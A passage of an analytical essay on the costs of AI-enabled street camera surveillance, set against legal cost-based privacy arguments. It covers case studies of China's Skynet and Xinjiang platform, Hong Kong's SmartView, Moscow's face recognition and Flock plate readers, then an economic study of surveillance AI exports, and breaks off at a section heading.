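Matching those faces takes little computation. Comparing 50 million embeddings with a watchlist of 1,000 people takes about 50 trillion operations, or 50 seconds on a chip that sustains 1 TOPS. Comparing them with a register of all one million residents takes a thousand times as long, about 14 hours. Chips run well below their advertised speed, but a few ordinary servers would still be enough to do the matching for the whole city.

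| | Human operators | Central servers | Chips in the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the centre each day | 432 TB of video | 432 TB of video | 2.6 TB of records |
| Who or what does the watching | 2,500 staff | 313 boxes | 10,000 chips |
| Cost of the watching | $44 million a year | $0.3–1.6 million, once | $25,000, once |

The big saving comes from replacing people with any kind of machine. Moving the machine from the server room to the lamp post saves about another million dollars, but this matters less than it seems to because the city has other costs besides the watching.

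### What stays expensive

Flock Safety, an American company, rents number-plate cameras to police departments and neighbourhoods. Its first customers were homeowners' associations, whose boards could approve $2,000 to $3,000 a year for a camera without a long procurement process, according to *Flock and the Future of Safety in American Cities* by the venture capital firm a16z. The firm has invested in Flock and writes admiringly about it, but has no obvious reason to get the price wrong.

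At that rate, 10,000 cameras would cost $20 million to $30 million a year. A $2.50 chip is 0.1% of one camera's subscription for a year, or 0.02% of its subscription over five years if the camera lasts that long. Even an Ambarella-class chip at $15 would be only slightly more than 0.1% of the five-year total. The subscription price overstates what a city would pay to build the same system itself, because it includes Flock's profit and sales staff. The price of a bare camera is a stricter comparison. The cheaper of the two Hikvision 7 Series cameras that an Australian retailer listed cost A$950, roughly US$620, and a $2.50 chip would be 0.4% of that.

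A government would therefore discourage very little surveillance by making vision chips more expensive. Doubling the price of every chip would add $25,000 to a $25 million bill.

The rest of the money goes on things that have not become much cheaper. Someone has to put up poles, run power and data cables to them, clean the lenses and replace damaged cameras. A city that wants video as evidence still has to store it, even if the cameras also send records of what they detect. Face matching also needs a register of faces and names. The embeddings of a million residents fit on a memory stick, but getting a usable photograph and the right name for each of them is a job for a national identity programme, and the vision chip does not help with that.

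Police officers' time costs far more than the chips. If the system wrongly flags one record in 100,000, then 50 million records a day produce 500 false alerts. If each alert occupies two officers for 20 minutes, at $50 an hour each, the false alerts cost about $6 million a year. Two days of this work cost more than all the chips. If the error rate were ten times higher, the city would need ten times as many officers to check the alerts or, more likely, the officers would start to ignore them.

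Mistakes can also cost money in court. The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies* describes an arrest involving Flock's system, after which the arrested man and the officer settled for $35,000, enough to buy 14,000 chips.

Flock mostly sells the network behind its cameras. Its system scans 20 billion vehicles a month and pools the results in a nationwide database that its users can search, according to The Flaw. With thousands of connected cameras, police can see where a car has been all month, instead of only who used a single street. The company, now valued at more than $8 billion, can charge for that long after the hardware has become ordinary.

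Searching video by description raises costs again. Schneier, in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, quotes a report on intelligence officers who can search huge volumes of video for a person who has changed clothes several times in a day, or for a recently repainted vehicle. A European official in the report calls this the ability "to look for behaviour, not objects". A $2.50 chip that saves one good picture and a line of metadata can't answer most questions of this kind, because nobody knew at the time which details would matter later. A city that wants such answers has to keep much more of the video and run large models over it, and its costs are then closer to those in the middle column of the table.

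### What following one person used to cost

American lawyers had a version of this argument before cheap vision chips arrived. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, but for different reasons. The majority relied on the physical act of attaching the device. Five justices, in two opinions, thought that tracking someone for that long violated a reasonable expectation of privacy in itself.

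Justice Samuel Alito's opinion rested largely on cost. Before computers, Alito wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were practical, because following someone for a month took a large team that only an unusually important case could justify. Alito gave no figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) did. Its title comes from Alito's joke that the eighteenth-century equivalent of a GPS tracker would have been a very small and very patient constable hidden in the suspect's coach.

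"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" estimates that an FBI agent costs about $50 an hour, based on $130,962 a year in average pay, benefits and an allowance for long hours, spread over 2,600 working hours. Following someone on foot without being noticed takes five agents, or $250 an hour. Using five cars adds $25 an hour for fuel and wear. A GPS device takes four agent-hours to install and remove, at $200, plus a $40 monthly subscription, regardless of how much the suspect drives.

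| Method, over 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $275.00 |
| Radio beeper, with two agents following in a car | $105.30 |
| One agent on foot | $50.00 |
| Phone location from the network operator | $0.04 to $4.17 |
| GPS device on the car | $0.36 |

The beeper, a radio transmitter that police hid in a suspect's car or belongings, cut the cost of covert pursuit by a little more than half, while GPS cut it by a factor of about 770. In the 1980s the Supreme Court had allowed police to use beepers to follow cars on public roads without a warrant, and Bankston and Soltani thought the two ratios could explain the different result in *Jones*. They proposed as a rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and needs legal limits if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less.

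The reasoning behind the rule comes from the legal scholar Harry Surden, who argued that high costs can work as an unwritten right. Nobody needs a law against following every citizen if no police force can afford to do it. Once technology removes the expense, lawmakers or judges have to replace the lost protection with a written one. The FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers running at the time of the *Jones* ruling. Secretly following that many people would have taken 15,000 agents, and the bureau had 13,785.

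One objection is that the rule punishes police for being efficient. Bankston and Soltani answer that they welcome ordinary improvements and object only to sudden, very large gains in power that come with no new safeguards. They admit that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. I think their answer works for GPS, but the rule is harder to apply to a street camera network for other reasons.

### Applying the ten-times test to cameras

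If the city of one million pays $25 million a year for its 10,000 cameras, in the middle of the range that Flock's early prices imply, it spends $25 a year per resident, or about three-tenths of a cent an hour. An hour of covert pursuit costs nearly 100,000 times as much.

The comparison makes the cameras look cheaper than they are, because an agent in a car sees everything the suspect does, while a camera sees only the people in front of it. If the network has a given resident in view one hour in every hundred, each hour of observation costs about 29 cents. That is still close to a thousand times cheaper than the five cars and slightly cheaper than GPS. The result of the test is the same under any reasonable assumption.

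The camera network costs $25 million whether the police use it to track one suspect or everybody. A GPS device, renewed every 28 days, costs about $3,100 a year for each target. GPS is therefore cheaper below about 8,000 targets, and the cameras are cheaper above that number. Tracking the whole city by GPS would cost more than a hundred times as much as using the cameras. This is worrying because a police force that already owns the network pays almost nothing to add another person to it, so it has no financial reason to track only suspects.

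Bankston and Soltani expected any technology for mass location tracking to fail their test, because the cost per person approaches zero as the number of targets grows. They left equipment out of their calculations, reasoning that police spread its cost over many cases. That omission makes little difference for a GPS tracker, but equipment is nearly the whole cost of a camera network. Leaving it out makes the calculated cost of following each person close to zero, even if the city took years to pay for the system.

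The choice of starting point matters just as much. A network of AI cameras easily passes the tenfold mark when compared with human operators, but it costs only a few per cent less than a network that already analyses its video on servers, which is too small a saving to trigger the rule. A police force that moved from recording to server analysis, then to AI cameras, then to search by description might never take a single step large enough to trigger it. Bankston and Soltani partly address this by comparing each technique with the previous generation of technology, but somebody still has to decide where a generation begins.

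American courts have not adopted the test. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court required a warrant for long records of a phone's location, and noted how cheap such tracking is. It also said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. The Court did not decide whether a camera that recognises faces and stores millions of them still counts as conventional, which is the question the cost argument raises. The Fourth Amendment also restrains only government, so it does not cover a homeowners' association that rents a licence-plate camera.

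### Would cheaper servers have had the same effect?

The main argument that cost limits surveillance is about wages. As Stanley points out, nobody wants to pay for police officers to watch every block around the clock, and AI cameras offer much the same thing without the wages. The calculations above support the point about wages, but they give much weaker support to the idea that the chip in the camera made surveillance affordable.

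Without NPUs in cameras, a city could still have sent its video to a server room and paid $31 to $157 a camera for the analysis, compared with $2,000 or more a year per camera for the system. Any government that could afford the poles and the network could also have afforded the analysis. For a large, well-wired city that has already decided to watch its streets, I think the objection is correct, because cheap servers would have done nearly as well and cheap chips in the cameras were a convenience.

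AI cameras could bring automated surveillance to a country road or a poor suburb with no fibre, where sending video to a server room would not work, at least not at a similar price. Video at 4 megabits a second comes to 1.3 terabytes a month for each camera, far too much for a mobile phone network. The records from an AI camera come to less than 8 gigabytes a month, about as much data as a moderately heavy phone user uses. A chip that draws a watt can also run from a small solar panel and a battery. Such a camera needs no trench, power connection or fibre, which are among the expensive parts of a street camera. Axera already sells camera chips for solar-powered models that connect over a mobile network.

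The chips also change how a city comes to own the technology. Server analysis is a separate purchase, with its own budget line and perhaps its own council debate. With AI built into 44% of new cameras, a department that replaces a broken camera may acquire face capture without asking for it, and then need only a change of settings or a new recorder to start using it. I don't know of good evidence on how often this happens, and it may be rarer than it sounds, since matching faces still takes a register and somebody willing to load it. But if it happens often, the total cost of the system is the wrong number to look at, because nobody decided to pay it.

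Another difference is who can stop the surveillance. A city that sends its video to a commercial AI model depends on a company that can set rules, monitor use and cut the city off. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), written after OpenAI signed a contract with the US Department of War, argues that AI companies should track the use of AI to collect, analyse or de-anonymise people's data at mass scale as a risk alongside cyberattacks and bioweapons, and that the safeguards they build matter more than the contract language. Those safeguards require a company to be able to see how its model is used. A detector running on a $2.50 chip sends nothing back to the engineers who trained it, and they cannot switch it off once the camera is installed.

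## What have states and police forces built at home?

Police in mainland China, Hong Kong, Moscow and the United States can now search the records of a large camera network for a particular person or car. The laws in these places differ, and so does the share of the processing done inside the camera.

### Skynet and Sharp Eyes

Police have built camera networks known as Skynet (*Tianwang*) in Chinese cities since the mid-2000s. Sharp Eyes (*Xueliang*), which followed about ten years later, extended coverage to small towns and villages and tried to connect cameras that different departments had bought separately. The aim, stated in the 2016 national five-year plan, was to watch all public space in China, according to Biometric Update's *Hong Kong police are integrating CCTV with Beijing's Sharp Eyes project*.

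Neither programme is a single system. Local police write their own tenders and choose their own suppliers, and the resulting systems often cannot exchange data. *Designing Alternatives to China's Surveillance State*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes a mixture of automated and manual work that suffers from unreliable basic data, incompatible systems and human inefficiency. The government had envisioned dossiers that update themselves in real time.

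Tenders are good evidence of what police wanted, because a force has to describe a system before anyone can bid for it. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) cites an estimate by ChinaFile, an online magazine, that China's central and local governments spent $2.1 billion on surveillance cameras between 2016 and 2020. ChinaFile based the estimate on procurement records. In 2022 the *New York Times* published a study of more than 100,000 bidding documents. According to one from Fujian province, a police system there held 2.5 billion face images at any one time. Fujian has roughly 41 million residents, so that is about 60 images per resident, which implies that the system stores the face of everyone who walks past its cameras.

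The police use such archives mainly to follow people they already have an interest in. Samantha Hoffman, who studies China's use of technology for security, told CNN that the systems tend to track lists of particular people, such as those with a history of mental illness or of joining protests. The CNN report, Yeung's *Hong Kong plans to install thousands of surveillance cameras*, also cites a *New York Times* finding that police used face recognition, among other tools, to find people who had protested against Covid restrictions in many cities in late 2022.

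Cameras, recorders and servers each do some of the analysis. In training slides from about 2020, Hikvision offered Chinese police both cameras that capture faces themselves and recorders that find faces in ordinary video, and a buyer could mix the two. Servers handle searches of billions of stored images. The most ambitious cities run their servers as a "city brain", which *Tyranny of City Brain* describes as a combination of AI and cloud computing that gives the authorities much more precise control.

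Chinese law permits all this in broad terms. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows cameras and identification equipment in public places where they are necessary for public security, and requires signs announcing them. State Council regulations in force since April 2025 make operators of public security cameras keep footage for at least 30 days, whereas privacy rules elsewhere usually limit how long footage can be kept.

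### How many cameras does China have?

Published estimates of the number of surveillance cameras in China differ by a factor of five. The research firm IHS Markit projected in 2019 that China would have 540 million by the end of 2021. Chinascope's *626 Million Surveillance Cameras Are All over China* calls that a low estimate. Comparitech's *The world's most surveilled cities* gives 700 million, or 494 per thousand people, and says they "form the SkyNet project". IDC, another research firm, projected 2.76 billion by 2022, or about two per person, according to Song's *IDC predicts China to have 2.76 billion surveillance cameras by 2022*.

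The IDC projection for China is not credible. Manufacturers shipped 185 million network cameras worldwide in 2020, and at that rate China would have needed fifteen years of global output to reach the projected number. Analogue cameras add to the total, but not enough to make up the difference.

Comparitech's figure of 700 million could be roughly right for all the cameras in China, including those in shops, factories and homes, but it is almost certainly wrong for Skynet alone. Chinese state television said in 2017 that the network had about 20 million cameras. Spending also suggests a number much smaller than 700 million, since ChinaFile's total of $2.1 billion would come to $3 per camera. That total leaves out unpublished tenders and everything governments bought before 2016, but 700 million cameras at even $100 each would cost more than thirty times as much.

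Counting public and private cameras together also distorts comparisons between countries. CBS News reported an IHS Markit finding that the United States had nearly as many cameras per person as China. Most American cameras were in places such as hotels, restaurants and offices, while the Chinese government paid for cameras that watched public space.

*Surveilling Surveillance* (2021) estimated the number of cameras in each city by using software to search street photographs for likely cameras. The researchers then scaled up the confirmed count to allow for the 37% of cameras that the software missed and the parts of each city that the photographs did not show. The method can't find indoor cameras or show who owns the ones it finds, but other people can check it. Anyone quoting a national total for China should say whose cameras it includes.

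### The police platform in Xinjiang

Most of China's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority, live in the far-western region of Xinjiang. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a database that combines records from many sources and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch described it in 2018 from procurement notices and interviews. In 2019 it published an analysis of the phone app that officers used to enter data and receive orders, which it had reverse-engineered with help from a Berlin security firm.

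Cameras, some with face recognition or infrared vision, were one of several sources of data. Checkpoints read identity cards and number plates, and other devices collected identifiers from passing phones. Officers typed in much of the rest after visiting people's homes. The app prompted them to look into people who used an unusual amount of electricity, avoided the front door or had little to do with their neighbours.

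According to leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for its internment camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. Human Rights Watch concluded that many of the surveillance practices, perhaps all, violated China's own laws.

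The analysis that caused the harm ran in the central database. Better camera chips would have added little, because the platform relied on checkpoints that nobody could avoid and on a very large number of officers with phones.

### Hong Kong's SmartView network

Hong Kong's police began SmartView, their CCTV programme, in April 2024, and its finances are unusually public because the legislature had to vote on the funding. According to the funding paper from the police and the Security Bureau, Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the "SmartView" programme* (2026), the police had installed about 5,000 cameras by the end of 2025 and connected about 6,000 that belonged to other departments and organisations. They want about 60,000 by 2028 and 6,500 more by 2031. Lawmakers raised concerns about the cost but approved the full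 HK$4.07 billion (about US$520 million), according to TVB News' *LegCo approves $4.06bn for expanded "SmartView" surveillance network* (2026).

| Item | HK$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic connections | 1,311 | 32% |
| Implementation services | 956 | 24% |
| Hardware (servers, cameras, storage, network equipment) | 893 | 22% |
| Software | 353 | 9% |
| Contract staff | 216 | 5% |
| Everything else, including contingency | 337 | 8% |

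Security secretary Chris Tang told lawmakers that the cameras account for only 1% of the total, according to The Standard's *Security chief defends 4b hyper compressed budget for CCTV expansion*. That is about HK$41 million. If the police buy all 55,500 additional cameras, it comes to US$94 each, or more if many of them already belong to somebody else. Putting a US$2.50 vision chip in every one would cost about US$140,000, less than 0.03% of the budget.

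Fibre is the largest item because the cameras send their video to the centre. At 4 megabits per second each, 66,500 cameras would send 266 gigabits per second. The police want the footage itself, as evidence and to watch events live.

The hardware other than cameras comes to nearly US$2,000 per additional camera, whereas analysis alone should cost $31 to $157. Storage, network equipment and installation presumably account for most of the gap. Still, it suggests that a city pays much more for its server room than the price of analysis boxes would imply.

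The police estimate that SmartView will free working time worth HK$19.7 million a year from 2028, about an eighth of what the new phases will cost to run in the early 2030s. They do not expect to save money on staff, and are paying extra for a capability they did not have before.

### Cameras that waited for servers

In July 2025, Senior Superintendent Eric Leung said that many of the Hong Kong police's new cameras could already recognise faces, according to RTHK's *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025). The police did not yet have the central system needed to use the function, which Leung said would start "when our backend is ready". The Standard reported that the police would not reveal how many cameras this covered and would choose where to use face recognition based on each camera's height and lighting. The police hoped to begin by the end of the year, but switched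 it on across the network on 16 November 2026, according to Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report.

"Across the network" means that the police can use face recognition on any suitable camera, but only some cameras run it at a given moment. Shortly before the launch, a police superintendent said that limited computing resources ruled out running it on every camera. Officers could, the superintendent said, direct those resources to particular cameras for round-the-clock analysis. The source is *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), a round-up of Hong Kong press reports.

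Given the shortage, the central servers are probably finding and encoding faces for a large part of the network. If the cameras did this, the centre would only have to match the faces, which is light work. The servers would have to do all three steps for other organisations' ordinary cameras, and one police officer said that face recognition could run on those feeds too. The funding paper also describes the next stage as a central "AI-powered video analytics toolbox".

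### The police account and the critics' account

The police describe two uses. In a retrospective search, officers enter a suspect's face and look for it in footage from chosen cameras and periods. In live tracking, the system raises an alert when a particular person appears. During a trial in October 2026, the police entered a photograph of a person in their eighties who was missing from a care home and found them within 90 minutes of the report.

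An officer of at least inspector rank must approve each use. The police also told a mainland state newspaper that only a few trained officers have access, that the system logs every operation, and that people review whatever it flags before acting on it. Zhao (2026), in *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, reports that the police limit storage to 31 days for footage and 180 days for face recognition data.

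By the end of October 2026, the police had credited SmartView with 2,192 solved cases and 2,831 arrests. Almost all of these came before face recognition, which the police had only just begun to test, so the credit should go mainly to recorded video, number-plate reading and being able to call up footage from a desk. The police have not said how many of the cases they would have solved anyway.

Critics of Hong Kong's police cameras point to the city's national security law. Beijing imposed it in 2020, after the mass protests of 2019, and the authorities have used such laws to jail activists, journalists and political opponents. The Hong Kong Police Force's *SmartView* page lists national security first among the camera programme's four purposes, ahead of preventing crime. Steve Tsang, director of the SOAS China Institute in London, told CNN in 2024 that the cameras could be used for political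 repression under the law. Radio Free Asia (2024) reported fears of total monitoring amid the continuing crackdown on dissent.

Hong Kong protesters had feared that "smart" lamp posts would be used for surveillance. In 2019 they tore down one that officials said collected only data on traffic, weather and pollution. The activist Joshua Wong, now in prison, asked whether the government could promise never to put face recognition in the lamp posts. The police now list smart lamp posts among the places where they mount SmartView cameras.

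Hong Kong's officials reject the comparison with repression. They point to camera networks in Britain, Singapore and Germany, and Police Commissioner Joe Chow has called face recognition a guarantee for law-abiding citizens. The Standard's *Facial recognition could come to HK's CCTV network* reported that Chow confirmed the dense coverage of mainland cities as the target and said, "The more cameras, the better." On published figures, Hong Kong would still be far from that target in 2031, when SmartView would have about 9 cameras per thousand residents. Comparitech puts the average for mainland cities at about 440, though that figure probably includes many private cameras.

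There is less evidence for a separate worry, that SmartView is a branch of the mainland's Sharp Eyes programme. Biometric Update's report connects the two, but this may be a confusion of names, because SmartView's Chinese name also translates as "sharp eyes".

Normann Witzleb, a privacy scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told CNN in 2024 that it was too soon to judge, and asked whether recognition would be live, who could authorise it and which image databases the police would search. The police have since allowed live recognition, which an inspector can authorise without asking a judge. Reports of the November briefing contain little about the databases.

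An even more important gap in the reporting is whose data the police keep for 180 days. *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入* (2026), the Chinese version of the press round-up, notes that no report says whether the stored data covers only people the police have searched for or everyone who passes a camera. Storing data on everyone would make this mass surveillance rather than a targeted tool with long retention. The police say they keep the data that long because some crimes come to light six months or a year later. That reason makes most sense if the records include people who were not suspects at the time.

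The police would need little storage to keep these records. If 11,000 cameras each recorded 5,000 faces a day at 2 kilobytes per embedding, 180 days of records would take about 20 terabytes, which fits on one or two large disks. The police give the small size of the data as a reason for keeping it.

The legal basis is Hong Kong's general privacy law, which several experts told CNN is decades old and has broad exemptions for the police. In October 2025 guidance, the privacy commissioner said the public does not normally expect face recognition and tracking, so anyone using them needs strong justification. The police say the commissioner has raised no legal objection to the next step, connecting shopping mall cameras. The first four malls could join by the end of 2026, and their owners can decide whether to post a SmartView notice.

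### Moscow

Moscow's city government had well over 100,000 cameras before it could use them to recognise faces. Many film the entrances of apartment blocks and send video to a city-run data centre. In 2017 the city tested face recognition software from a Russian company, NTechLab, on a few thousand cameras. Moscow's technology chief told Bloomberg that running the software on all the city's cameras would cost too much. Live recognition spread through the city in 2020, and the metro later added its own system, Sfera.

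Recognition runs on servers, so the cameras only have to supply a clear enough picture, and the city can upgrade its software without touching the cameras. In 2023 Reuters traced some of the servers' computing power to processors from the American companies Nvidia and Intel.

The best-documented case comes from Russia, where Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Pictures of the ride appeared on the messaging service Telegram, and police identified him from these and from security footage. They arrested him in the metro a few days later, and a court fined him 20,000 roubles for demonstrating alone without notice. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia neither confirmed nor clearly denied using face recognition, but the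 court saw no other explanation for how quickly the police had worked.

After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the police began to use the cameras before protests as well as after them. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that face recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. On days when they expected demonstrations, police stopped metro passengers whose faces were on a watchlist, and often released them hours later without charge. The same method can be used to enforce conscription. Men reported that police had stopped them in the metro during the mobilisation of autumn 2022, and in April 2023 the city's military commissar said that cameras would help find men who ignored their call-up.

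Officials in Moscow defend the network as a way to catch criminals and find missing people, and it does both. But Russian law sets hardly any limit on its other uses. It allows biometric data to be processed without consent in connection with the administration of justice, which the European Court of Human Rights found far too broad. Moscow courts had already dismissed a challenge by the activist Alena Popova. The European judgment had no practical effect, because Russia had left the Council of Europe, which oversees the court, in 2022.

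### Number-plate readers in the United States

The largest police camera network in the United States records cars. A Flock Safety camera photographs each passing vehicle, and software reads the plate and notes the make, colour and details such as a roof rack. Flock normally deletes the records after 30 days. A police department can search the records from its own cameras and from those of any agency that shares with it.

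In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said the woman's family feared for her safety. Documents that came out later that year showed that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus.

404 Media also found more than 4,000 searches that local police had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, had no contract with Flock at the time, but it could ask a willing local officer to run a search.

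Some states had already passed laws against this. California forbids its police to give plate data to federal or out-of-state agencies, but the news organisation CalMatters reported in June 2025 that departments in the state had done so anyway. In October the state sued El Cajon over its data sharing. The Illinois secretary of state found that US Customs and Border Protection had gained access to data from the state's cameras, and Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI systems and authoritarianism, cites the Californian reporting along with reporting on Russia's use of face recognition.

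Flock responds that each customer owns its data and decides whom to share it with, and that the system logs every search and the reason given for it. Journalists discovered most of this through those logs. But an officer can type almost anything as the reason, and sharing depends on settings that a city may not understand. Mountain View, California, switched off its cameras in early 2026 after finding that a nationwide search setting had let federal agencies query them without the police department's knowledge.

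Courts have so far mostly allowed the networks. Two local drivers sued over the Flock cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, arguing that the cameras amounted to the prolonged tracking that the Supreme Court had restricted in *Carpenter*. A federal judge let the case go ahead in 2025 but ruled for the city in January 2026 because the cameras could not yet reconstruct the whole of a person's movements, a reason that becomes weaker as the city adds cameras.

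American police used automated plate readers long before Flock, usually with a dedicated computer in a patrol car or at a fixed site. Many of Flock's cameras run on solar power and a mobile connection, so they need onboard processing to detect cars and select which pictures to send. Searches run on Flock's cloud servers, as does the sharing that all the disputes are about.

### Which of them needed AI in the camera?

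| System | Where the analysis mainly runs | Could ordinary cameras have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet and Sharp Eyes | Cameras, recorders and police servers, depending on the place | Yes, with more recorders and servers |
| Xinjiang platform | Central database | Yes, and cameras were only one source |
| SmartView | Probably mostly central servers, though some cameras can recognise faces | Yes, and some of the connected ones probably do |
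| Moscow | City data centre | Yes, and they did |
| Flock | Picture selection in the camera, searching in the cloud | Only where there is mains power and a fast connection |

Of the five systems, Flock comes closest to depending on the chip in the camera, and it is the only one that identifies cars instead of faces or people. The systems in Xinjiang and Moscow, which have the best-documented political detentions, depended on that chip least. Both were in use before AI accelerators were common in vision chips. Authorities were using the Xinjiang platform to send people to camps in 2017, and Moscow had live recognition across the city in 2020, when only about one in seven new vision chips had an accelerator.

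This is strong evidence against the idea that cheap chips made these systems possible, but cheaper chips could still help them spread. Moscow started with a few thousand cameras because analysing all of them cost too much. Nine years later, Hong Kong has a much larger budget per camera and still cannot run face recognition everywhere at once. Cameras that find and encode faces themselves would take most of this work off the servers. Hong Kong's police already own some, and they have money for tens of thousands more cameras by 2031.

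## Who exports AI cameras, and what happens in the countries that buy them?

Police in Kampala, Belgrade and Tehran use cameras built by foreign companies, many of them Chinese. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. Chinese firms made 250 of these sales and American firms 215, while firms from the other 34 countries made the remaining 72%.

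These figures come from the 2025 version of the study. The *American Economic Review* has invited the team to resubmit it, according to Kao, so some numbers may still change.

### How the economists counted

The researchers started from the bibliography of a 2019 report on AI surveillance by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Software downloaded each of its 1,300 entries and extracted the seller, the buyer and the year, and a research assistant checked the results. Only 313 entries described an actual sale. The team then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the report, another 15,351 documents, which brought the total to 1,377 deals. Because a report about surveillance states might favour notorious companies, they repeated the search using a financial database that lists 2,878 surveillance AI firms, which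 added the last 259 deals.

To test the software, the researchers read all 206 documents about Google that it had rejected and found only two real deals. The method therefore misses little of what companies announce.

A larger problem is that the data leave out sales that companies do not announce, such as a police force's purchase of Hikvision cameras from a local distributor. The data also stop in 2021, when AI chips for security cameras were only beginning to sell in large numbers.

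The study counts deals involving facial recognition companies, not chips or cameras, and the deals vary widely. They include Huawei's safe city project in Laos, the German company Bosch's security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau, and an Israeli sale that helped Brazil's federal police seize a drug smuggler's assets, which doesn't sound like a camera system. The team found prices for only about 5% of the deals. The median was $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for the rest, so this small sample does not show Chinese sellers winning with smaller contracts, though nobody knows how much equipment each contract covered.

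### China's lead

China exports a great deal of everything, so a long list of Chinese deals might reflect general commercial strength. To separate the two, Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robots, drones and genomic products, for which the United Nations publishes trade statistics. They limited the comparison to the 100 largest economies and estimated:

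trade = β₀ + β₁ · China + β₂ · AI + β₃ · (China × AI) + controls

"Trade" is 1 if an exporter sold a particular technology to a particular importer, and 0 otherwise. "China" is 1 when the exporter is China, and "AI" is 1 when the technology is surveillance AI. The controls account for the size of both economies and the distance between them.

The estimate of β₁ is −0.026, so China is about as likely as other exporters of its size to sell the other technologies. β₂ is −0.356, so a typical exporter is 36 percentage points less likely to sell surveillance AI to a given country than to sell it another advanced product. China is 12 points more likely to do so (−0.356 + 0.474 = 0.118). β₃, the difference between these two gaps, is 47 points.

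China's advantage in exporting surveillance AI looks overwhelming partly because only 33 of the 100 countries compared exported any. Against the United States alone, the advantage shrinks to 17 points, which is still large. The researchers attribute it partly to subsidies and partly to contracts with China's police, which gave firms money and street-camera footage to train on. Firms that won such contracts became more likely to export.

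### Who buys, and when

The study classifies buyers by Polity score, a standard rating of political systems. Countries scoring 7 or more count as mature democracies, and the rest count as autocracies or weak democracies.

Mature democracies averaged 18.2 deals each, against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Beraja and colleagues' finding that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI is relative to their imports of other advanced technologies. Among countries of similar economic size and distance from the seller, the less democratic group is 3.8 percentage points less likely to import other advanced technologies, but only 0.5 points less likely to import surveillance AI.

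Relative to its other exports, China is 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The equivalent American figure is about zero. Formal bans by American firms do not explain the difference. Only three of the 23 US companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced bans on such exports, the first in 2018, and American sales leaned further towards mature democracies before then.

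| What the team compared | Estimate (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| China's advantage in surveillance AI over other exporters | 47.4 | 3.0 |
| Less democratic countries' extra appetite for surveillance AI, from any seller | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| China's extra sales of surveillance AI to less democratic countries | 22.2 | 10.3 |
| The same for the United States | −1.5 | 7.7 |
| Rise in the chance of a Chinese deal when unrest rises by one standard deviation | 7.3 | 4.1 |

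The last row covers the timing of purchases. The team measured unrest with GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world, and looked at purchases by autocracies and weak democracies before, during and after years of unrest. The chance of a Chinese deal rose in the same year as the unrest but not beforehand, which counts against the idea that these governments were already increasing their purchases. Chinese arms sales followed the same pattern, but China's other advanced exports did not, and neither did purchases by mature democracies.

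This is the weakest of the three main results. The estimate is less than twice its standard error, although adding controls for trade and economic size raises it to 9.7 points with a standard error of 4.8. The definition of unrest is also very broad, covering investigations, threats and expressions of disapproval as well as riots. The comparison with the United States is not very informative either. The study reports no significant rise in American sales after unrest, but the American estimate is larger than the Chinese one and too imprecise to rule out much.

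A year is also a short time for a government to choose a supplier and sign a contract after a protest, so some of these purchases were probably under negotiation before the protests began. Elections could produce the same pattern without the protests causing the purchases, because elections bring both protests and public spending.

### Do the purchases damage democracy?

Beraja and colleagues also compared the quality of elections in 2005–2007 and around 2020. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, election quality fell more in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in turbulent years.

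The study does not show that the cameras caused this, and the team does not claim that it does. They suggest that the imports and the decline "may be joint outcomes" of governments increasing their control. A ruler who jails opposition candidates is likely to buy cameras and guns too, and would have jailed the candidates even without the cameras.

Some of the study's own checks support the same conclusion. Purchases from the United States in turbulent years were associated with a decline of about the same size, though the estimate was noisier, so it is hard to attribute the decline to anything specific to Chinese technology. When the team counted only smart city deals, the category closest to street cameras, the estimate fell by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimate was also indistinguishable from zero for the part of the index that measures fair elections.

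One of the 21 countries that bought the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With groups this small, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in five.

### The safe city package

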